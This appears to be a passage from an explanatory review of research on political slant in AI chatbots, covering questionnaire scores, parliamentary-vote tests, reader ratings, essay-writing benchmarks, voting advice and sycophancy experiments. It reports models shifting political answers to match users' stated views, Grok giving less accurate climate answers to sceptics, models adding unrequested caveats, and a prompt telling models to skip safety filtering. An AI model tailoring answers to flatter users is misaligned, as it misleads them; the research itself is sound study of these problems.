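| Model | Political Compass: economic | Political Compass: social | SapplyValues: economic | SapplyValues: authority | SapplyValues: progressive |
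|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −5.4 | −6.1 | −2.0 | +1.7 | +5.2 |
| GPT-4o | −2.8 | −4.9 | −2.9 | +0.2 | +5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.6 | −5.5 | −1.7 | +1.4 | +3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −6.5 | −7.8 | −3.7 | +1.3 | +7.4 |
| Grok 4 | −0.4 | −5.8 | +1.5 | −4.4 | +5.9 |
| Command R | −1.4 | +0.6 | −2.8 | +0.1 | +2.7 |

Negative economic scores are left-wing, and positive authority scores are authoritarian. GPT-5 looks strongly libertarian on the Political Compass but slightly authoritarian on SapplyValues. Of the 26 models, 21 fall on the authoritarian side of the SapplyValues scale, most of them near the middle. Across all the models, the Political Compass social score had almost no correlation with SapplyValues' authority score (0.05) and a much stronger one with its progressive score (−0.64). The "libertarian" label therefore mostly reflects progressive answers about cultural topics,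 such as sex and religion, rather than views on the power of the state.

The economic results are more consistent. All 26 models were left of centre on the Political Compass, and all except Grok 4 were left of centre on the other two tests. All 26 were also on the progressive side of the cultural scales.

Sakhawat and colleagues found the scores very stable, with differences between models accounting for about 90% of the variation. But they used the same prompt wording in all ten repetitions, so they measured how much the answers vary by chance and could not tell whether different wording would change them.

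In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (September 2026), Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to eight open models, four from Google's Gemma 3 family and four from Alibaba's Qwen 3. They used 300 combinations of language (14 in all), instruction wording, option order, and whether the options had letters or numbers. The larger models still landed on the libertarian left on average.

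Individual scores varied with how the test was given, however. Changing the language often shifted a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. One instruction told the models to accept each statement's premise without applying a safety filter. When the models wrote out an answer before choosing an option, this instruction moved the social score towards authoritarian by 0.6 to 3.1 points in every version tested. It made the models more likely to agree with any statement, including the one about racial superiority. Reminding the models that they were taking a political test tended to move their scores slightly towards the centre, so presenting the questions as a test can affect the result, as the apparent identity of the person asking might.

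To find out how the test calculates its scores, Debevc and colleagues submitted 372 sets of random answers to the website. They found that only 18 statements affect the economic score, while 43 affect the social score and one affects neither. Switching one economic answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by 1.1 points on average. Grok 4's economic score in the table above is −0.4, so a different answer to one statement could have put it right of centre.

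The scoring can also make a failure to answer look like a political position. A model that chooses at random will score close to 0 on both scales and look centrist. One that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", will score about 0 on the economic scale and +4.4 on the social scale, and look authoritarian. Debevc and colleagues reversed the order of the options in some runs so that such habits would cancel out.

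In a check of individual answers, the smallest Gemma model gave left-leaning or libertarian answers half the time, as guessing would, so its central position was meaningless. The largest Gemma model, which had the clearest lean, gave such answers about 70% of the time on both scales, and the other 30% or so pointed the other way.

### Voting on real motions

Researchers can avoid relying on statements selected for a questionnaire by using parliamentary votes instead. For *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), Chen, Burakowski and colleagues collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from Norway's and 2,480 from Spain's. They removed the introductory arguments, left only what each motion would do, and told the models to vote for or against. The models could also abstain on the Spanish motions, because Spain's parliament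 allows abstentions.

In all three countries, the models voted most like left-wing and green parties and least like conservative and far-right ones. In the Netherlands, for example, they agreed least with Geert Wilders's PVV and Forum for Democracy. To place the models on a political map, Chen and colleagues worked out a formula that predicted political scientists' scores for each party from the party's votes, then applied it to the models' votes. The models came out centre-left overall.

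Chatbots look more moderate on the map of Dutch parties than on the Political Compass. On culture, where low scores are progressive, the Dutch progressive parties score about 1 or 2, while the models scored about 5 or 6, close to the Christian Democrats. Chen and colleagues tested different models from the questionnaire studies, mostly small or older ones such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, so their results don't directly contradict the questionnaires. But the results suggest that a model can side with the left on most votes without sharing all of its cultural views.

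Voting tests also have weaknesses. A model that tends to answer "for" will agree more with parties that support many motions, regardless of their content. The mix of motions also depends on which parties propose the most. But the pattern held when the researchers reworded the voting instruction for the Dutch and Norwegian motions, though the smaller models sometimes changed individual votes.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues kept each motion the same and changed only the party named as its proposer, much as the hiring studies changed only a name. In all three countries, GPT-4o mini was less willing to support a motion when it was attributed to a right-wing party. Support for motions attributed to left-wing parties rose less consistently, and some models became more favourable to almost every party. Human voters might do the same, using a party's name as a clue to what a vague motion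 would lead to.

### Why one score is not enough

Most of the models tested with the surveys of real Americans, the three questionnaires and the parliamentary votes came out left of centre, even though these methods have different flaws. A faulty prompt could explain one of these results but is unlikely to explain them all. The left-of-centre lean is the best-supported finding from this kind of research, at least for models that have to choose an answer.

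It is much harder to establish how far left a model is, or whether it is further left than a rival. GPT-5 is well to the left of GPT-4o on economics on the Political Compass, but slightly to the right of it on SapplyValues. Ranking the two by either score would therefore reflect the choice of test as much as any difference between the models.

A score also combines which side a model takes with how strongly it answers. When Debevc and colleagues told the largest Gemma model to respond as a centrist, the share of economic answers at either extreme fell from 61% to 21%, but the share leaning left fell only from 71% to 64%. A developer could therefore move a model closer to the centre of the chart mainly by replacing "strongly agree" with "agree".

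A model's questionnaire score also doesn't reliably predict what it will do in other tasks. Sakhawat and colleagues had the same 26 models rate the political leaning of about 1,000 news articles. The models' economic positions on the questionnaires explained less than 1% of the variation in their errors on economic news. A company that wants to know whether a model will label news fairly would learn more by testing it on news than by giving it a questionnaire.

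Many political disputes do not fit on a left-right scale. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, most of them outside US politics. On all five questions about China, which included Tibet and the treatment of minorities, the Chinese model DeepSeek sided with the Chinese government and GPT-5 opposed it. On disputes between countries with different languages, such as Greece and Turkey's dispute over Aegean islands, models tended to favour the side whose language was used in the prompt.

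## What slant appears in ordinary answers and writing tasks?

Most people who ask a chatbot about the death penalty want a few sentences of explanation rather than a choice between "agree" and "strongly agree". Political scientists Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford therefore studied ordinary written answers. They put 30 questions on subjects such as gun control, tariffs, school vouchers and birthright citizenship to 24 models from eight companies, and asked 10,007 Americans to judge the answers.

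### How readers judged the answers

Each person made 18 judgements, comparing two models' answers without knowing which models had written them. Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that people said whether one answer was more biased, or both or neither were, and then which way the bias leaned. The team combined the 180,126 judgements into a score for each model, where zero means no slant and a negative number means a slant towards the Democrats.

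Harrison reports that readers in the study saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw this slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in models from seven. Republicans thought the slant was stronger, but Democrats agreed on its direction, so it is hard to attribute the result to Republican irritation.

The size of the slant varied widely between models. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17 and leaned towards the Democrats on 27 topics, while an early version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02 and showed no slant on 21. Across each company's models, readers saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's as in Google's, and rated those of Elon Musk's xAI second most slanted. The team later repeated the exercise with the major models available by late summer 2025. Hall reports in *AI’s Political Architecture* that xAI's Grok then scored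 furthest left and only Gemini avoided a noticeably left-leaning score.

The death penalty answers show what readers were reacting to. Readers placed an answer from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba on the left. It favoured abolition, arguing that human life is always valuable and that people deserve a second chance, and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. They placed an answer from Amazon's Nova fairly far to the right. They saw Gemini's answer as neutral. It gave strong arguments on both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

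Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also tried telling the models to be neutral. The answers then contained more words such as "complex" and "balance", and readers saw less slant in them. The effect was strongest among Republicans, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), a summary from the researchers' own lab. Readers were also more inclined to trust these answers. In the later round, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers they considered unslanted highest for quality, above answers that favoured their own side.

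Hall warns that how slanted an answer seems is not a reliable guide to whether it is correct. He and his colleagues mostly chose questions with no clear right answer, so their results reveal little about how people would judge a chatbot that stated an unwelcome fact. Hall suspects that a tone of "I'll just tell you facts" could itself strike readers as biased. He also sees a drawback in instructing a chatbot to be neutral, since an answer that treats every change as complicated may favour the status quo.

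### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 the Washington Post used political questions designed by researchers to test six newer models. A reporter read each answer and recorded whether it included a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The newspaper tested the models behind the chatbots, with personalisation turned off, and limited every answer to 30 words. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives these figures:

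| Model | Only left-leaning | Both sides | Only right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 47% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 93% | 0% |

Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) reports the same numbers for the four best-known models. The percentages are consistent with a 30-question test, in which one answer would change a model's result by about three percentage points.

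Grok and Gemini, which Mediaite described as by far the most balanced, both gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones, by seven points. But Grok was balanced only on average. It gave a one-sided answer to almost three questions in four, while Gemini nearly always presented both sides. Somebody who asked Grok a single question would probably have heard only one side, and which side depended on the topic. On transgender rights, for example, Grok gave only a right-leaning position, as The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on "conservative principles", still leaned left in this test.

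The Post has a business relationship with OpenAI, one of the companies it tested. OpenAI (2025) announced that ChatGPT would show summaries of the newspaper's reporting, with quotes and links. The Post disclosed this in its article. There is no sign that the partnership softened the findings, since OpenAI's model had the most one-sided results of the six.

A bigger problem is the word limit. Thirty words leave room for one argument and perhaps a hint of another. The author of *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* reran the test on two of the models and then removed the Post's conditions one after another. These were the shares of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments:

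| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's instructions | About 80% | 38% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No instructions at all | 34% | 9% |
| No instructions and no fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The Post had also told the models to write at a ninth-grade level and not to give "the essay" a title. The title instruction seemed to matter more than the reading level, though the difference was within the margin of error. The author guesses that the word "essay" prompts a model to argue for one side.

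The last row includes only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. One excluded question asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. The Post treated "yes" as the right-leaning answer, although most Republicans would probably reject it. Only Gemini's answer included an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the economy, and this helped Gemini look balanced. An answer that simply opposed conquest was marked left-only.

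The rerun undermines the 80% figure as a description of ordinary use, but it does not show that GPT-5.5 is free of slant. The author also had two newer models rescore the answers more strictly, looking for any preference between the sides, and about 73% of GPT-5.5's answers leaned at least somewhat to the left. Most of the lean was mild, and only 21% of the answers failed to give right-leaning arguments serious attention. About 30% of Claude Opus 4.8's answers showed some leftward preference.

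These stricter scores came from two LLM graders, language models that score other models' answers. OpenAI and Anthropic made both the graders and the models they scored. The companies' own tests, described in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), also use automatic scoring, which Hall considers a weak basis for public trust.

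### Essays, poems and speeches

People also ask chatbots to write texts such as essays and speeches. If these are slanted, they can reach readers who never used the chatbot, and the person who requested them may not have asked for any particular point of view. To measure this slant, *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) starts from five collections of real chatbot conversations.

The researchers first identified 212 political issues in users' requests, from cryptocurrency rules to the Yugoslav Wars. Four annotators then removed the subject from real writing requests, leaving 3,916 templates such as "write a blog about ___". They kept users' spelling mistakes, including "poeem". Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative wording, for example "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Combining every issue, wording and template gives about 2.5 million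 prompts.

The method's main strength is its variety of templates. A model may write one essay in favour of an issue because of how the request was worded, but if it takes the same side in hundreds of essays, songs, scripts and speeches, the issue itself is a much more likely explanation.

Röttger and colleagues ran a sample of 1,000 templates on eight models that were current in November 2024. An LLM grader sorted the models' responses into "only pro", "mostly pro", "neutral", "mostly con", "only con" and refusals. The researchers checked the grader against 500 texts they had labelled by hand, and it almost never mistook a text in favour of something for one against it.

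When the request took no side, every model had a usual stance on at least 70% of the issues, meaning that at least half of its texts on each of those issues fell into the same category. GPT-4o mini had a usual stance on 180 of the 212 issues. It was usually neutral on 69 of these, including the ethics of abortion, and usually took the same side on the other 111. Few users would want a balanced essay on some of those 111, such as domestic violence. But the model also wrote consistently in favour of gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, on which Americans are divided.

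Users could usually override these tendencies. GPT-4o mini usually complied with requests for a positive text on 167 of the issues and for a negative text on 197, but it often added unrequested caveats. The more favourably a model wrote about an issue by default, the harder it was to get a purely negative text about it. Two students who request opposing speeches on carbon emissions may therefore each get the side they asked for, but with caveats weakening only one of the speeches.

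To find out whether the models' stances were partisan, Röttger and colleagues compared them on 20 of the issues with votes cast by Democrats and Republicans on the website iSideWith. They scored each issue by subtracting the share of texts or voters opposed from the share in favour. If 60% of a model's texts support a policy, 20% oppose it and the rest are neutral, the model scores +0.4.

Each model was closer to Democratic voters than to Republican voters on at least 17 of the 20 issues. The models' average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. On ten issues, the models went further than the voters of either party. On the death penalty, for instance, Democrats were almost evenly split, at −0.04, while the models scored around −0.5. The voter data came from volunteers on a website, and the 20 issues were those that appeared in both datasets, so the direction of the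 lean is more reliable than its size.

### The Swedish election of 2026

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) used Sweden's September 2026 election to apply this method to newer models and in a country with eight parties in parliament. They took most of their 107 issues from voting advice applications, online quizzes that match voters with parties. They combined the issues with 77 writing tasks, translated into Swedish, and with neutral, positive and negative wordings. Six models produced 148,302 texts.

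An LLM grader sorted the texts into the same categories as before. Bruinsma and colleagues then counted "only pro" as +2, "mostly pro" as +1, neutral as 0, and the two negative categories as −1 and −2. For the proposal that Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok produced 11 texts that were only in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 only against. Three refusals do not count towards the score:

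(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) ÷ 74 = −0.46

The other five models averaged +0.83 on the same proposal.

The voting quizzes also record each party's position, from −2 for "completely disagree" to +2 for "completely agree", on 97 of the issues. This made it possible to calculate the average distance between each model and each party, which could range from 0 to 4. Here are four of the eight parties, ordered from left to right:

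| Model | Left Party | Social Democrats | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Gemini | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Mistral | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| GPT | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, but only by a small margin. The Centre Party was almost as close to GPT, and the centre-right Moderates were almost as close to Grok. After a correction for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. Bruinsma summed up the results in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), saying that the models often end up towards the middle of Swedish politics.

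Part of this comes from how the distances are measured. The quizzes have no middle option, so no party has a position of 0. A model that always wrote perfectly balanced text would be at least one point from every party on every issue, and it would look closest to the party that least often chose answers containing the word "completely". GPT's usual stance was neutral on 77 of the 107 issues, so its place in the middle mostly reflects balanced writing rather than centrist views.

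The supposedly neutral prompts also tended to suggest an answer. For example, a request for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the euro" invites arguments for the euro. No model was usually negative about any of the 107 proposals, although the list included both lower taxes and higher taxes on the rich. The five models other than Grok wrote favourably on average about the opposing proposals to add a third legal gender and to repeal the Gender Recognition Act.

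Grok's differences are harder to explain this way, because it opposed the proposal for a third gender but supported the repeal more strongly than the others did (+1.92 against +0.79). It was also much more willing to argue that teachers and health workers should have to report undocumented migrants (+1.22 against −0.03), and it wrote more favourably about banning burqas in public and deporting people with dual citizenship. These results suggest a conservative slant on particular subjects, even though Grok's overall distances from the Social Democrats and the Moderates were almost identical.

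Bruinsma and colleagues had not finished checking the LLM grader against human coders, so small differences between the models deserve little weight. They also reached the models through an outside service instead of the chatbot apps. The tests included no earlier conversation, so a regular user could get different answers.

### Why the tests can disagree

OpenAI's model gave the most one-sided answers in the Post's test and the most balanced ones in the Swedish study. The languages differed, and the model versions may have too, but answer length probably matters more. The Post allowed 30 words, while the Swedish study allowed roughly enough for several paragraphs. In the rerun of the Post's test, GPT-5.5 quickly became more balanced when it was allowed longer answers.

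The tests also count different things as slant, so the same answer can get different ratings, each correct by its own test's rules. An answer might give four detailed reasons for abolishing the death penalty, then add that supporters see it as justice for victims. The Post's reporter would probably have marked it as presenting both sides. The grader in *IssueBench* would label it "mostly con" and count it with the texts against the death penalty. Members of the public who saw it next to a more even answer would probably call it left-leaning.

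People may also react to things that the other methods ignore, such as a dismissive adjective or the order of the arguments. That makes their judgements closer to what users experience, but also harder to automate. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that language models were poor at predicting which answers people would consider biased. LLM graders do much better on narrower tasks, such as identifying which arguments an answer contains. In the rerun of the Post's test, GPT-5.6 Sol's labels matched the newspaper's in 178 of 180 cases. Large surveys remain too expensive for companies to run regularly, according to Harrison, and most will probably keep relying on the narrower measures.

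### Left in one country, centrist in another

Whether an answer counts as left-wing or right-wing depends on the country. In the Post's test, GPT-5.5 supported single-payer healthcare, in which the government pays for everyone's care, a left-wing position in the United States. In Sweden, the same answer would hardly distinguish one party from another, because taxes already pay for most healthcare. The Swedish quizzes covered other issues, such as whether central government should run the system and whether private providers should be allowed to pay dividends.

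The number of parties also affects which party a model appears closest to. In a two-party comparison, a model slightly left of the midpoint is closer to the Democrats, even if its answers differ from their positions on many issues. With eight parties, the same model may have parties close to it on both sides. Parties also combine policies differently. Bruinsma and colleagues say the Social Democrats are slightly left on economics but have moved right on crime and defence, so a model that resembles them need not resemble American Democrats.

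In the Post's test, Grok 4.3 gave slightly more left-only than right-only answers, in American terms. In the Swedish study, it was as close to the Moderates as to the Social Democrats, and closer to the nationalist Sweden Democrats than to the Left Party. Bruinsma and colleagues think political context helps explain why their results differ from the clear Democratic lean in *IssueBench*. But *IssueBench* used older models and English prompts, so comparing the two studies cannot show how much of the difference comes from the country.

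Models voted most like left-wing and green parties on motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. In Denmark, Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues gave several widely used models a candidate quiz from the 2022 election, and the results ranged from centrist to left of centre, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). Brandl also said that the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for.

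### Asking which party to vote for

Chatbots' voting advice can be slanted without leaning left or right. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four chatbots with two established voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. The chatbots kept recommending the same two parties, whatever the user asked. Their top recommendation was either the far-right PVV or the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA more than 56% of the time, and over 80% of the time for one chatbot (*AP warns*, 2025).

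Chatbots recommended the PVV somewhat more often than its left-wing rival, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). The models that voted on Dutch parliamentary motions agreed with the PVV less than with almost any other party, but they were giving their own answers, whereas a chatbot that recommends a party has to match someone else's views to it. A chatbot could write left-leaning essays about immigration and still recommend the PVV to everyone who wants less of it.

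The authority said that the chatbots tended to recommend one of these two parties to voters whose views matched any right-wing or left-wing party. They could therefore recommend a far-right party to a moderately conservative voter without mentioning a better match. Most of this would cancel out on a left-right scale because the chatbots were sending people towards both ends, but it harms the parties in between and the voters who would have preferred them.

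The authority did not accuse the companies of doing this deliberately. It attributed the problem to the way chatbots work and warned voters not to use them for advice, according to The Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025). The Princeton researchers found that ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate outright before the 2026 US midterms. A chatbot that behaves this way would avoid most mismatches of this kind, but any slant in its other answers would remain.

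## Does the answer depend on who is asking?

Most of the tests described so far gave the model no information about the person asking. Real users reveal a good deal about themselves. A man who asks a chatbot to polish a letter to his gun club has hinted at his politics before he asks about voter ID laws. Models tend to be sycophantic, so he may get a more conservative answer than his sister, who asks the same question after getting help with a leaflet for a climate march.

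When a chatbot slants its answers toward each user's views, the slant has no fixed direction. If half of its users get answers that lean one point to the left and the other half get answers that lean one point to the right, the average slant is zero, even though every answer is slanted. The slant is also hard for users to notice because each sees only answers they agree with.

### Changing only the asker's politics

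Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, collected 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They first gave the models two tests, the Political Compass Test and a 25-question political quiz from Pew, along with 1,540 Pew survey questions, with no information about the asker. They then repeated both tests and the 500 survey questions on which Republicans and Democrats differed most, adding a sentence before each question but keeping the questions and answer options the same. In one version the sentence was "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," and in another "progressive Democrat" replaced "conservative Republican."

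For each survey question, the researchers used the Wasserstein distance to test whether the model's answer was closer to those of real Democrats or real Republicans. On the 30 most partisan questions, they also asked the models which option the asker wanted to hear.

| Stated identity of the asker | Questions answered more like Democrats (range across six models) | Times the model said the asker wanted the Democratic option (average) |
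|---|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The conservative sentence cut the share of Democratic-leaning answers by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. All six models then answered more like Republicans on most of the questions. On the Political Compass, five of the six moved from left of centre to right of centre, and GPT-4o moved about halfway to the centre.

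The progressive sentence had much less effect, raising the share by 10 to 17 points. The models moved a distance of 0.081 towards Republicans after the conservative sentence, about eight times the 0.010 they moved towards Democrats after the progressive one.

Törnberg and Schimmel think this happens because a survey question suggests who is asking, even without added context. When they had the models describe that person, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, a pollster or someone similar, and most gave the multiple-choice format as the reason. If models also associate researchers with left-leaning views, a study of political slant would partly measure how models respond to researchers.

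### How much of the lean is a guess about the asker?

The eight-to-one ratio is weaker evidence for this explanation than it looks, because the models had less room to move left. They started at about 74%, which left 26 points above them and 74 below. As a share of the available room, the two effects were nearly equal, at about 58% for the progressive sentence and 61% for the conservative one, using the middle of each range in the table.

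Distances have a similar limit. In the earlier example with four options, a model that chose option 2 was 0.7 steps from the Democrats on average. No other single option was closer, so a progressive cue could not have improved its score. A conservative cue could have moved it to option 3, reducing its distance from the Republicans from 1.2 steps to 0.8. Any model that starts on the left and adapts to its user will therefore tend to produce a lopsided result, whatever it "assumes" about researchers.

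Törnberg and Schimmel also report that the models that leaned furthest left at the start shifted the most to the right after the conservative sentence, with a correlation of 0.80. They argue that a model with a firm left-wing ideology should have resisted the cue. But a model's shift is its final position minus its starting position, so the comparison uses the starting position twice. If all six models had ended at the same point, the correlation would have been perfect, even if their starting positions had differed only by chance.

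Their figures for the 30 most partisan questions show how much this matters. The correlation between a model's starting lean and its change works out at 0.83, but the correlation with its final position is only 0.55. With six models, even a correlation of 0.80 narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The wording may also be a problem, because a model could read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer as a conservative Republican would. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the shift. Their best evidence that it doesn't explain all of it is the prompt "I'm a researcher at the Heritage Foundation studying policy attitudes," which is hard to read as a request to play a part but still moved the answers to the right, though by less.

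The models' statements about what the asker wanted are the most direct evidence that the models made a guess about the asker, but a model that considers the Democratic option correct might just assume that the asker wants the correct answer. When the models rated the unnamed asker's politics from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, almost at the midpoint.

Giving the asker an ordinary identity also had little effect on the answers. Törnberg and Schimmel tried "an ordinary American answering a survey", a student with civics homework and a retiree with a postal survey. On the 30 most partisan questions, the ordinary American and the retiree moved the answers about 0.03 further from the Democrats, and the student had almost no effect, while the conservative Republican moved them 0.47. If the left-leaning answers were mainly tailored to liberal researchers, the retiree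 should have received noticeably different ones.

The experiment shows that a stated political identity can reverse a model's apparent politics. It is much weaker evidence that the usual left-leaning result is itself sycophancy. Törnberg and Schimmel do not claim that the lean would disappear under a neutral prompt, and they doubt that anyone can write a prompt that suggests nothing about who is asking.

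### Who the user is and what the user thinks

A user can reveal a political identity without giving an opinion, or give an opinion without revealing an identity. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 13 models comment on 450 short news items, each containing evidence for both sides of a policy dispute. One item reported that stricter air quality rules had increased both investment in renewable energy and costs for manufacturers.

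Each model commented on a news item under four conditions. The first gave it only the news item. The second added a description of the user, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives", one of nine political groups defined by Pew. The third added a left-wing or right-wing opinion from the user but did not indicate a group, and the fourth added both. Three LLM graders scored the comments from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), and Fu and colleagues measured how far each addition moved the score.

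Models' answers shifted in response to both a user's opinion and a user's group label, but a model that shifted a lot in response to an opinion did not necessarily do so in response to a label. When a user gave both, the shift was usually smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts.

Fu and colleagues also gave five of the models a political persona in the system prompt. The persona changed a model's starting position but had little effect on how far the user could then move it. A company could therefore bring a chatbot's default answers closer to the centre and leave its sycophancy almost unchanged.

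### Revealing politics in conversation

Few people tell a chatbot outright that they are a progressive Democrat, so the scripted users in Timoneda's experiment revealed their views gradually. Each user greeted the chatbot, explained why the topic was on their mind and expressed an opinion over several messages. On abortion, for example, the five kinds of user ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The user then asked "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer.

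The experiment consisted of 7,500 conversations with six systems about abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and pineapple on pizza. Timoneda used the three commercial systems through the API and ran the three open models himself. Two LLM graders first decided whether each answer took a position. An answer that presented both sides without endorsing either counted as a refusal, so "refusal" here includes many answers that a user might find helpful. The graders then placed the abortion answers that took a position on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

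Timoneda describes five types of behaviour. An "engager" answers most users and adapts its position to theirs, while a system with a "fixed position" gives most users the same answer. An "abstainer" declines to take a position with nearly everyone. A "selective abstainer" answers some groups of users much more often than others, and a "conditional engager" usually declines but adapts to the user when it does answer. These were the results on abortion:

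| System | Answers that took no position | Movement towards the user's side, per step of the five-step scale | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0.79 | Engager |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 1.53 | Conditional engager |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 0.43 | Conditional engager |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.73 | Conditional engager |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 0.30 | Selective abstainer |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | – | Abstainer |

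GPT-5.5 averaged 6.8 when it knew nothing about the user, 8.4 with strongly liberal users (1.6 points higher) and 4.8 with strongly conservative ones (2.0 points lower). These two shifts are much closer in size than Törnberg and Schimmel's, which had a ratio of eight to one, as one would expect if most of the models they tested were already so far left that they could move little further.

Claude's slant was mainly in which users it took positions with. It took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else. Some of the positions it gave those conservatives were liberal and some were conservative, so it wasn't simply agreeing with them. Nobody could discover the difference in rates from a single conversation.

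The figures for systems that seldom answered are much less certain than those for GPT-5.5. Claude's figure rests on 65 answers and GPT-5.5's on 649, and the conversations in which a system does take a position may be unusual. As a severe check, Timoneda gave every refusal the score that would most weaken the pattern. On abortion, only GPT-5.5 still moved towards the user.

A chatbot can also decline to take a position only after the conversation has stopped being neutral. In an analysis he had not planned in advance, Timoneda scored the systems' replies while the users were still explaining their views. By the last of these replies, DeepSeek averaged 2.9 with strongly conservative users and 6.9 with strongly liberal ones, and Mistral averaged 3.7 and 8.3. Both systems then declined to take a position on most of the direct questions. Grok, by contrast, argued for restrictions on abortion when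 talking with strongly liberal users.

### Where the systems adapt and where they don't

All six systems adapted their answers to the user when asked about pineapple on pizza. Even Gemma, which never took a position on abortion, usually gave pineapple lovers and pineapple haters the answers they wanted. Timoneda concludes that developers chose restraint on politics, since the systems are clearly able to agree with people. The pizza result confirms this ability, but it does not show that a company chose each pattern deliberately, because training can produce differences that nobody planned.

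GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave almost identical answers about climate change to people who accepted the scientific evidence and people who doubted it. Gemma never departed from the scientific consensus but took no position in nearly half of its answers to sceptics. Grok scored 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the consensus when it had no information about the user, and 6.8 with strong sceptics. In between a fifth and a third of its answers to sceptics, it described the warming as mostly natural and the threat as exaggerated. Sycophancy made these answers less accurate as well as more slanted. Every system condemned Nazism, whether or not the user had expressed sympathy for it.

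The abortion conversations ended with a question about gun control, which the user had not mentioned. Only Grok's answers about gun control followed the user's views on abortion. The other systems had enough information to do the same, since every system put users in the right order when asked to place them on a scale from conservative to liberal.

Timoneda ran the same abortion conversations with Grok 3 in February 2026 and with Grok 4.3 five months later. Grok 3 rarely took a position until the user had pressed it twice, and then it adapted to both liberal and conservative users. Its answers averaged 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 took a position sooner and still adapted to conservatives, but its answers to strongly liberal users were between 3.9 and 4.7.

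A single score for political slant would have missed most of this change. With refusals counted as 5, the midpoint, Grok 3 averaged 5.1 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.7. Both would have looked centrist, even though strongly liberal users got strongly liberal answers from Grok 3 and slightly conservative ones from Grok 4.3. The comparison doesn't show whether xAI intended the change, and Timoneda can't repeat the Grok 3 test because that version is no longer available.

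### Real accounts before the 2026 midterms

Scripted users make comparisons easy, but unlike real users, they have no earlier conversations for ChatGPT's memory to draw on. Real users seldom choose what that memory stores. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, found that ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without the user asking.

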